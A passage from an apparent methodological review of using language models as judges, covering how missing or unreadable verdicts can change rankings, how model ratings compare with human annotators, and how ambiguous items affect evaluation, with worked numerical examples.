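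Random replacement can't fully explain the low kappas on this dataset, since Mistral 7B always gave a valid answer and still scored below zero. All eight models with a valid response rate of at least 78% had kappas between −0.03 and 0.01. When such different models all score close to zero, the cause may be the prompt or the way the human labels were matched to the answer options. Comparing the stored prompt with a few labelled items would be a good first check.

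The failures are linked to the topic, since the models tend to offer medical help instead of a label. They may also depend on the label a model would have given, if models are least likely to give one when a case looks serious. This is easy to test by calculating the valid response rate at each level of seriousness in the human labels.

### When the rule changes the ranking

In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which version of a system ranked first depended on how unreadable verdicts were counted. DrugAudit is a set of 3,772 questions about medicines, and DrugClaw answers them by searching drug databases. Its linear mode searches once, while its graph mode links the records it finds, checks whether they are sufficient and can search again. Two model judges compared each answer with a reference and replied "Yes", "Partial" or "No", worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points.

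For graph mode, 47% of the verdicts from Llama 3.1 70B and 50% of those from gpt-oss-120b were unreadable, compared with 30% and 35% for linear mode. The main results exclude these verdicts, while an appendix counts them as "No". The table shows the overall score under both rules. This score combines the judge's score (40%) with measures of the quality of the cited sources (60%).

| System | Llama, dropped | Llama, counted as "No" | gpt-oss, dropped | gpt-oss, counted as "No" |
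|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugClaw, graph mode | 0.632 | 0.504 | 0.623 | 0.489 |
| DrugClaw, linear mode | 0.626 | 0.548 | 0.591 | 0.512 |
| GPT-5 without tools | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.494 | 0.490 |

Wang and colleagues point out that DrugClaw still leads under both rules, with linear mode replacing graph mode at the top. But graph mode falls to third, just behind GPT-5 without tools.

The effect is larger on the judge's score alone. With Llama as the judge and unreadable verdicts dropped, linear mode scores 0.66 and the best competing system, DeepEvidence, scores 0.46. If unreadable verdicts are counted as "No" instead, the published overall scores imply that linear mode falls to 0.46 and DeepEvidence stays at 0.46. Counting them all as "Yes" would raise linear mode to about 0.76. Graph mode would score about 0.36 if they were all counted as "No" and about 0.83 if they were all counted as "Yes".

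Wang and colleagues suggest that judges struggle with graph mode's longer answers, which combine several claims. The failures do seem to depend on the answers, because the two judges mostly failed on the same ones. If their failures were unrelated, about 27% of graph mode's answers would have readable verdicts from both judges, but 50% do.

However, length can explain at most about half of the failures. Graph mode refused to answer about 1,820 questions, but "no data" was the correct answer to only 917. Llama should have marked all the other refusals "No", yet 97% of its readable verdicts on refusals were "Yes", so it gave readable verdicts on at most about 950 refusals. At least 870 of its roughly 1,770 unreadable verdicts were therefore on refusals, and nearly all of those refusals should have been marked "No".

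Dropping these verdicts therefore makes graph mode look better than it is. A researcher could record them as "No" without a judge, because refusing to answer an answerable question is always a "No" under the judge's instructions.

### Failure rates that differ between conditions

Comparing two conditions can give misleading results if more judgments are missing from one than from the other. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a judge's earlier answers in a conversation affect its next one. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about program code, forum comments and meals. Each question came either alone or after 5 to 50 others whose answers were mostly "no", mostly "yes" or evenly divided.

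Of the 84,088 replies, 5,965 (7.09%) had no readable answer. The rate was 9.71% for items presented alone and between 6.29% and 7.38% for items presented after other questions, a difference too large to be due to chance. Two models, Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, produced 68% of these unreadable replies, often by saying that the answer depended on something.

Temkit measured the effect of earlier answers on the share of replies that gave a target answer. The target was "yes" after mostly "yes" answers and "no" in the other two cases. The share fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points, or 0.17 standard deviations. Temkit interprets this as a shift toward "no", but the formula and several of its examples imply a shift toward "yes".

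To find out how much the unreadable replies could matter, Temkit calculated the effect twice, first replacing each one with the answer that would bring the effect closest to zero, then with the answer that would make it largest. The effect was −0.025 in the first case and −0.32 in the second. It is therefore negative whichever way the replies are filled in, but it could be almost zero.

The paper seems to have switched its descriptions of the two versions. It attributes the smaller effect to counting missing replies as the target answer for items seen alone and as the opposite answer for the rest. That would make the effect more negative under Temkit's formula. The range also seems wider than necessary, because the same missing reply to an item seen alone can count as "yes" in one comparison and "no" in another.

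Leaving out Claude Opus 4.6 didn't change the estimate of −0.17, but dropping hedged replies in general may still have made the overall effect look smaller than it was. Models probably hedge most on uncertain items, and the effect was −0.36 on the most uncertain items, compared with −0.15 on items that a model always answered the same way when they were presented alone.

### Agreement where both judges answered

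A study can measure agreement between two judges only on items where both gave valid verdicts. In *SciIntBench*, GPT-5.5 gave a valid verdict on 99.50% of 21,600 responses to requests about research, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 95.47%. Opus's rate fell to 92.96% for the requests that disguised misconduct most carefully.

The two judges agreed on 96.3% of the 20,548 responses for which both gave a valid verdict. Agreement would still have been high, at 91.6%, if they had disagreed on all the other 1,052 responses, and would have been 96.5% if they had agreed on all of them.

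The comparison with human annotators is less secure. Opus matched the majority human label on 91.5% of the 973 cases it judged, and GPT-5.5 matched it on 90.8% of 997. But Opus gave no valid verdict on 24 cases, and counting these as disagreements lowers its score to 89.3%, below GPT-5.5's.

The published breakdown suggests that Opus would still have scored higher than GPT-5.5 if no cases had been missing. Thirteen of the 24 missing cases involved "Covert" requests, the second most disguised type, on which Opus agreed with people only 77% of the time. If Opus had matched people on the missing cases as often as it did on others of the same type, its overall score would have been 91.3%. That is half a percentage point above GPT-5.5, a difference that could easily be chance.

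### When recounting changes little

Missing judgments don't always change a study's conclusions. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2026), seven open models judged whether answers to reasoning problems matched a reference. Each model judged 250 items ten times under each of three prompts, and 94.2% of the 52,500 judgments were readable.

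Zhang and Martinez measured a total error rate, the share of wrong answers a judge accepts plus the share of right answers it rejects. A judge that guesses at random scores 1 on average. They treated unreadable replies in three ways, as acceptances, as rejections, and as missing data to be dropped, and the choice changed the rate by at most 0.061.

A change of 0.061 is small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, which scored 0.094 and 0.908 in one of the tests. But it could alter the order of the four best models in that test, which scored between 0.094 and 0.132.

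The failures in this study were also concentrated in a few combinations of item, model and prompt. Zhang and Martinez excluded a combination if fewer than three of its ten judgments were readable, which removed 204 of 5,250. Each excluded combination must have had at least eight failures, so this 4% accounts for more than half of the roughly 3,045 unreadable replies. Asking the same model again about such an item would probably not help.

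A very low rate of invalid responses limits how much they can distort the results, whatever their cause. Counting every invalid response as the highest possible score instead of the lowest raises the average rating by the share of invalid responses multiplied by the length of the scale. If 2% of ratings on a scale from 1 to 10 are invalid, the difference is 0.02 × 9 = 0.18 points.

Some researchers accept more failures. Xu and colleagues altered a judge's internal activations to change its scores, and accepted any setting that kept at least 93% of its output valid. Their scale also runs from 1 to 10, so if 7% of ratings were missing, the range would be 0.63 points.

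### A check for clustered failures

Anyone with a study's item-level data can check whether its missing judgments could change the conclusion:

1. Count the valid and invalid responses for each type of item, human label, model and condition.
2. Recompute the score as if the judge had disagreed with people on every invalid item, then as if it had agreed on every one.
3. Report both results beside the main score, together with the counts from step 1.

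Suppose a researcher tests a verbatim prompt and a shorter one on the same 200 comments, of which people labeled 80 harmful and 120 harmless. With both prompts, the judge answers every harmless comment and agrees with people on 108 of them. It answers 75 of the harmful comments with the verbatim prompt and agrees on 45, but answers only 30 with the shorter prompt and agrees on 18.

| | Verbatim prompt | Shorter prompt |
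|---|---|---|
| Valid responses, harmful comments | 75 of 80 | 30 of 80 |
| Valid responses, harmless comments | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Agreement, invalid responses dropped | 78% | 84% |
| Agreement, weighted by human label | 78% | 78% |
| Agreement if every invalid item disagreed | 76.5% | 63% |
| Agreement if every invalid item agreed | 79% | 88% |

If the researcher drops the invalid responses, the shorter prompt seems better by more than five percentage points. The counts in the first two rows show that agreement is 60% on harmful comments and 90% on harmless ones with either prompt, but with the shorter prompt most of the harmful comments are dropped because their responses are invalid. Weighting by the human label removes the difference.

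Weighting still assumes that, among comments with the same human label, the missing judgments would have been like the valid ones. The last two rows don't depend on that assumption. The shorter prompt could be anywhere from 16 points worse than the verbatim prompt to 11.5 points better, so we can't tell from these data which is better. Kappa for the shorter prompt could range from 0.14 to 0.75.

The two extremes are rarely realistic, so calculating what level of agreement on the missing items would change the conclusion is also useful. If agreement with the verbatim prompt is 78%, the shorter prompt is better only if the judge would have agreed with people on more than 60% of the 50 comments it failed to label. The judge agreed with people on exactly 60% of the harmful comments it did label, so there is no reason to prefer the shorter prompt.

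Reading the failed replies can narrow the range further. Some may contain a clear verdict that the parser missed, and each verdict recovered narrows the shorter prompt's range by half a percentage point. Whoever reads them shouldn't see the human labels, because knowing the expected answer could affect how they interpret an ambiguous reply.

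## What a comparison of model and human scores can show

A model judge can rank items in the same order as human annotators, give the same scores as they do, or judge well enough to replace one of them. Evidence that it does one of these things is often no evidence that it does the other two.

### Ranking, score levels and replacement

In Chiang and Lee's study, the models and the teachers ranked the stories similarly but gave them different scores. ChatGPT rated the human-written stories above GPT-2's, as the teachers did, but its average likability scores were at least a point lower than theirs (2.44 against 3.78 for the human-written stories, and 1.59 against 2.59 for GPT-2's). On relevance, text-davinci-003's scores were higher than the teachers', by 1.05 points for the human-written stories and 1.64 for GPT-2's.

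A researcher could use either model to find out which group of stories people rate higher, but not to get a good estimate of the ratings themselves. An editor who kept only stories with a likability of 3 or more would keep the average human-written story if they used the teachers' ratings, but reject it if they used ChatGPT's.

A researcher who has some human ratings can correct model scores that are consistently too high or too low by adding a constant. Adding 1.17 to ChatGPT's likability averages brings them within 0.17 points of the teachers'. No single constant works as well for text-davinci-003 on relevance, because the gap between the two groups is only 0.38 in its scores, compared with 0.97 in the teachers'.

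A model's scores can also be close to the human scores even when it ranks the summaries poorly. In SummEval, human raters gave the top score of 5 for factual consistency 89% of the time. Calderon and colleagues found that only one of their six models, Mistral 7B, had similarly lopsided scores. The others gave a 5 about 30% of the time. Mistral's consistency scores were therefore often identical to the human ones. But across all four qualities in the dataset, its correlation with the human ratings was 0.12, the lowest of the six.

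Whether a model can replace an annotator also depends on how well the annotators agree with one another. A model's correlation of 0.5 with the average human rating is poor if individual annotators reach 0.8, and good if they reach 0.4.

### The human upper bound

For datasets with several people's answers per item, Bavaresco and colleagues estimated how well a single annotator would do. They created an artificial annotator by drawing its judgments at random from the available human answers, leaving out items that only one person had judged. They did this 1,000 times and averaged the artificial annotators' agreement with the combined human judgment to get the human upper bound.

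A model can exceed this bound. On the recipes, GPT-4o's average correlation was 0.78 and the bound was 0.65. There are only 52 recipes, so chance may explain part of the difference, and Bavaresco and colleagues point out that their bounds are estimates. A more basic reason is that single annotators have lapses and personal tastes, which partly cancel out in an average. A model with fewer such quirks can be closer to the average than a typical annotator is.

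The bound can also be unfair to the model. The artificial annotator's answer is part of the average it is compared with, while the model's answer is not. Suppose each human rating is the sum of a judgment that everyone shares and a personal deviation. Let v be the variance of the deviations divided by the variance of the shared judgment. With k annotators per item, a single annotator's expected correlation with the average is

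√((1 + v/k) / (1 + v))

For a model whose own deviations have a relative variance of w, it is

1 / √((1 + w)(1 + v/k))

The table applies these formulas to people with v = 1 and a model with w = 0.5, so the model is the steadier judge. The last two columns compare the person and the model with the average of only the other annotators.

| Annotators per item | Person, own rating included | Model | Person, own rating left out | Model, same average |
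|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The same model falls below the bound with three annotators and above it with ten. When the average excludes the person's own rating, the model is above the bound in both cases.

If three annotators rated at random, the bound would still be about 1/√3 = 0.58, because each annotator's ratings are correlated with an average that includes them. Topical Chat, one of JUDGE-BENCH's sets of chatbot conversations, has three annotators, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08 and a bound of 0.56 for ratings. Much of that bound may come from this overlap, so a model that scores below it hasn't necessarily done worse than a person. The overlap is negligible in DICES, which has far more annotators per item. Its bounds are low because people disagreed, and the models' negative kappas are clearly worse than those bounds.

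### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed a test that avoids this overlap and ends in a yes or no. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, score how well that person's answer matches the answers of the remaining annotators, then score the model's answer in the same way. For categories, the score is the share of matches. For ratings, it is higher the closer the answer is to the others' ratings.
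2. Compute the share of items on which the model scores at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person scores at least as well as the model. A tie counts toward both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's share, because human work costs more. Test whether the model's share is significantly larger than what remains.
4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct the results for the number of tests.
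5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose that on 100 items the model and the left-out person tie 65 times, the person does better 20 times and the model does better 15 times. Counting ties for both, the person's share is 85% and the model's is 80%. If the person is an expert, the model has to beat 65% (85% minus ε), and its share is significantly higher (p < 0.01). For a crowd worker the threshold rises to 75%, and the model's five-point lead over it isn't significant (p ≈ 0.20).

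If the results for the other annotators were the same, the model could replace the experts but not the crowd workers, even though the data were identical. It would pass against the experts despite losing to them more often than it won. Passing therefore means that the model is good enough for its price. That is a reasonable basis for a staffing decision, but it doesn't show that the model judges as well as people do.

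The choice of ε largely determined the outcome in Calderon and colleagues' experiments. When they varied it for four models on ten datasets, no model passed with an ε below 0.05 except on a dataset of restaurant reviews. Above 0.3, all four passed on every dataset except SummEval and one other, which one model failed. A researcher who wants to claim that a model does better than people should set ε to 0.

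A model's accuracy alone doesn't predict whether it passes. GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38% of the time on the task of naming the relationship between two words, but it passed because the crowd workers agreed with one another only 33% of the time. On MT-Bench it matched the experts' majority 68% of the time and failed, even with the larger allowance for experts. MT-Bench's smaller sample of 120 items probably contributed to the failure, since GPT-4o did at least as well as the left-out person slightly more often there (77%) than on the word task (73%).

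Weak annotators are easier to beat, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed. Lopsided labels can also make the test easier to pass. Mistral 7B passed for factual consistency in SummEval, where it did at least as well as the left-out annotator on 87% of items. A program that gave every summary a 5 might also pass without ever finding an inconsistent one. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

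They also prove that the ideal judge under their test gives the majority label, or the mean rating, on every item. Such a judge would be a good replacement for annotators in a study of what most people think, but a bad one in a study of which comments offend a minority, because it would never give the minority's answer. A variant of the test gives minority opinions more weight.

### Unequal treatment of people and models

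Researchers have often removed some of the human answers before comparing the rest with a model's, and neither the upper bound nor the alternative annotator test accounts for this. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, which compares people and models on political texts, reports that crowd workers had to be native English speakers with an approval rating of at least 95%, pass all attention and bot checks, and finish within 48 minutes. The team excluded many people who failed the attention checks and one who took more than eight hours. Three others gave the same answer to all 20 of their texts, but the team kept them in the main analysis because it had not preregistered a rule against this.

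Model judges rarely face a filter like these checks or HREF's qualification test. JUDGE-BENCH even kept their failures in the comparison, as random answers.

This difference can create a score gap between people and models that behave identically. Suppose both give a careful yes/no answer 90% of the time and a useless one otherwise, and their careful answers match a reference label 90% of the time. If the researcher removes the useless human answers but replaces the model's with random labels, people score 90% and the model scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%.

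Combining answers on only one side of a comparison has a similar effect. In *Observational Equivalence*, models' agreement (alpha) with the majority label of three coders was 0.08 higher than their average agreement with the individual coders. Taking a majority vote among the models instead raised agreement with individual coders by 0.07. A study therefore makes a model look better than it is if it compares the model with the majority label but compares people only with one another.

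Researchers can also filter models by their results. *Observational Equivalence* recommends excluding models that agree with people much less than people agree with one another. This makes sense for researchers who need good labels, but those comparing models with people have to count the excluded models too, because the rule selects models for the agreement being measured. An attention check doesn't have this problem, since it doesn't depend on how a person labelled the texts under study.

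### The same codebook for people and models

The main experiment in *Observational Equivalence* is unusually strict about giving people and models the same information. It covers 14 political science studies: 13 from leading journals and one about climate change as a security issue, which the team chose as a hard case. For each study, 13 models and three people answered one yes/no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent, about each of 100 texts. The models ranged from Mistral 7B (2024) to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both 2026).

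The three coders were the paper's authors, all PhD students with training in political science, and they knew the hypotheses. They worked alone and didn't discuss difficult texts, because discussion would have given them information the models lacked. This made the comparison more even but lowered the standard the models had to meet, because trained coders would probably have agreed with each other more, as the team acknowledges.

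Most of the original studies had not published their codebooks, so the team made new ones. It designed a common template based on research on how to prompt models, then had GPT-5.5 draft definitions and rules of at most ten words each from each article. The team checked the drafts against the articles. People therefore followed text designed for models, the reverse of giving a model human instructions verbatim. Such brief rules may have left more room for disagreement than a full human codebook would.

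Agreement among the coders ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotional language in parliament. The table groups the studies into seven with an alpha above 0.4 and seven with an alpha below it. The figures for how often a third coder matched the other two are calculated from the published number of texts on which the coders disagreed.

| | Higher human agreement | Lower human agreement |
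|---|---|---|
| Alpha, coder with coder | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha, model with coder (without Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Two coders agree: third coder matches them | 93% | 84% |
| Two coders agree: models match the third | 89% | 81% |
| Two coders disagree: models match the third | 66% | 65% |

In the group with lower agreement, every model except Mistral 7B agreed with the coders more than the coders agreed with one another. A steady model can do this without understanding the texts better than the coders, because it adds fewer quirks that lower agreement than a second coder would.

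In the other group, the best models matched the human figure, but 0.47 is well below 0.61. The paper calls all these results comparable without defining how large a gap would still count as equivalence. On texts where two coders agreed, the 13 models together matched the third coder three or four percentage points less often than the other coders did. That gap is small, and the 13 models include the weakest ones.

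The models also tended to disagree with one another on the texts that divided people. In the group with higher agreement, two randomly chosen models would disagree on about 8% of the texts where the coders were unanimous and 25% of those where they split. If the coders had split only because of random lapses, there would be no reason to expect the models to disagree more on those texts.

A difficult text with one right answer could still divide both people and models, so the team asked five subject experts to label 20 texts each from two of the studies. The experts gave the same answer 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, but only 60% of the time on those where the models agreed least. The experts' disagreement on the latter suggests that the texts or the rules were ambiguous, although the sample was small.

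The 165 crowd workers used the same codebooks and each labelled 20 texts, half of which were chosen because the models disagreed about them. The workers' average alpha with the three coders was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts. The models were closer to the coders than the workers were in 11 of the 14 studies.

### Clearer rules and other prompts

If ambiguous rules cause disagreement, clearer rules should reduce it. The team tested this with a study of the advice US presidents received in Cold War crises, in which coders had to distinguish political content from military content. The revised codebook had fuller definitions, examples and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three coders rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the longer codebook.

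The coders' improvement is weak evidence because they had helped write the new rules and were labelling the same texts again. The crowd workers provide a cleaner test because the team randomly assigned them to the old or new codebook. Two randomly chosen workers would have disagreed on about 42% of the texts with the old codebook and 29% with the new one, a significant drop. The workers' agreement with the three coders rose from 60% to 66%, but that rise could be due to chance. This is close to the experiment missing from the studies of guideline revision, and it suggests that clearer rules can help people as well as models.

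The team tested seven open models with 64 prompts, made by switching six parts of the prompt on and off in every combination. The explicit classification rules raised agreement with the coders the most. Keywords for the category added 1.6 percentage points, and assigning the model a role added 1.3. The definition and a request to reason step by step each added about 0.6, and background on the paper and its data added 0.3. The definitions had at most ten words, so this small effect may not hold for longer ones.

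For six of the seven models, changing the prompt altered more labels on texts the coders disagreed on than on those they agreed on. Sensitivity to wording can therefore be a sign that a text is ambiguous. Mistral 7B was the exception, so with a weak model this sensitivity may only show that the model is unstable.

To check whether the artificial codebooks had produced the main result, the team repeated the comparison with three detailed codebooks from other projects. They changed little more than the format instruction, so this check is much closer to a test of verbatim prompts. The tasks were to sort sentences from British party manifestos into economic policy, social policy or neither, to identify nostalgia in European manifestos, and to sort reports of violence in Pakistan into 12 categories, using Halterman and Keith's version of the BFRS codebook.

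| Alpha with the original annotators | British manifestos | Nostalgia | Violence in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One original annotator with another | 0.45 | 0.56 | not available |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Another leading model | 0.44 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.57 (Gemma 3 27B) | 0.67 (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The strongest models agreed with the original annotators about as well as those annotators agreed with one another, but weaker models didn't always. On the Pakistan reports, the three authors' agreement with the original labels was only 0.46, well below that of the two models. The authors had no practice with the 12 categories, and the models may have seen some of the labels in training because the dataset is public. Each task had only 100 texts, but the results make it unlikely that the main finding depends on codebooks written for models.

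### When one answer isn't enough

Ambiguous items cause a further problem if annotators have to choose a single answer, a format called forced choice. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that forced choice can lead researchers to pick the wrong judge, because people and models may choose differently among answers they both consider reasonable.

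Suppose people label 100 comments as toxic or not toxic. Thirty are clearly toxic, 40 are clearly harmless, and 30 could reasonably be called either. When forced to choose, people call all 30 ambiguous comments "not toxic". Judge A labels every clear comment correctly but calls the ambiguous ones "toxic". Judge B gets ten clear comments wrong but calls the ambiguous ones "not toxic", as people do.

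| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear comments labelled correctly | 70 of 70 | 60 of 70 |
| Agreement with the forced human labels | 70% | 90% |
| Answers that people consider reasonable | 100% | 90% |

A researcher who relies on the forced labels would choose judge B, the only one that makes clear mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, and call the marked answers a response set. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the standard method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

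Which judge is better in the example also depends on what it is used for. Judge A is better for a website that wants to remove anything people could reasonably call toxic, because it flags all 60 such comments. For a researcher who wants to predict how people would answer the original question, judge B is better, because judge A would label 60% of the comments toxic when people labeled only 30% toxic.

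Researchers generally can't tell from forced labels which items were ambiguous. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), distinguishes three reasons human labels vary: raters interpret an item differently, make careless mistakes, or have to pick one of several answers they find reasonable. It shows that researchers can generally recover the response sets from forced labels only if the answer options cover every case, for example if raters have a "maybe" option and must use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

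Even with a verbatim prompt, a model can settle doubtful cases differently from the annotators if the instructions don't say how to settle them. A rule such as "if both answers are reasonable, choose no" would remove this difference, but only if the annotators had it too. For an existing dataset, a researcher can collect response sets for a sample of items and check how much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous items.

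### Whether human labels should prevail

*Observational Equivalence* concludes that human labels shouldn't automatically be treated as correct when a model disagrees. Its evidence supports this for tasks in which both the person and the model apply a written rule, such as deciding whether a loan condition concerns fiscal policy. If careful people and experts disagree among themselves on the same texts as the models do, a single person's label is a poor standard. Counting every difference from it as a model error would understate the model's ability.

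An ambiguous text can still have one answer that is better than the others. When the coders split two to one, the models matched the majority about two thirds of the time, more than the half expected from guessing. Many of these texts probably had a better reading that one coder missed. The models' answers also differed from a coder's on some texts that the other two coders found clear, and ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for those differences.

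There is more reason to treat human labels as correct when the researcher wants to measure people's reactions. If most readers dislike a story, a model that calls it likable is wrong about how readers see it, however well it follows the instructions. Trained annotators' labels can also deserve precedence over a model's because they reflect decisions that the written rules leave out. *Observational Equivalence* excluded such training by design, so its results don't show that models can match trained annotators.

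Agreement between model and human scores doesn't prove that either is accurate. Bavaresco and colleagues point out that people and models can agree because they share a bias. Clearer rules can also raise agreement while making the scores measure the wrong thing. If a rule counted every text with the word "tax" as fiscal policy, people and models would agree nearly perfectly but mislabel many texts.

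When some texts remain ambiguous, *Observational Equivalence* suggests reporting a category's share as a range. If 300 of 1,000 texts clearly belong to the category and another 150 could go either way, the share is between 30% and 45%. The paper uses disagreement among models to estimate which texts are ambiguous, then corrects the estimate with a random sample that people have reviewed. The random sample is essential because a researcher who reviewed only the texts on which models disagree would miss any mistake that all the models make.
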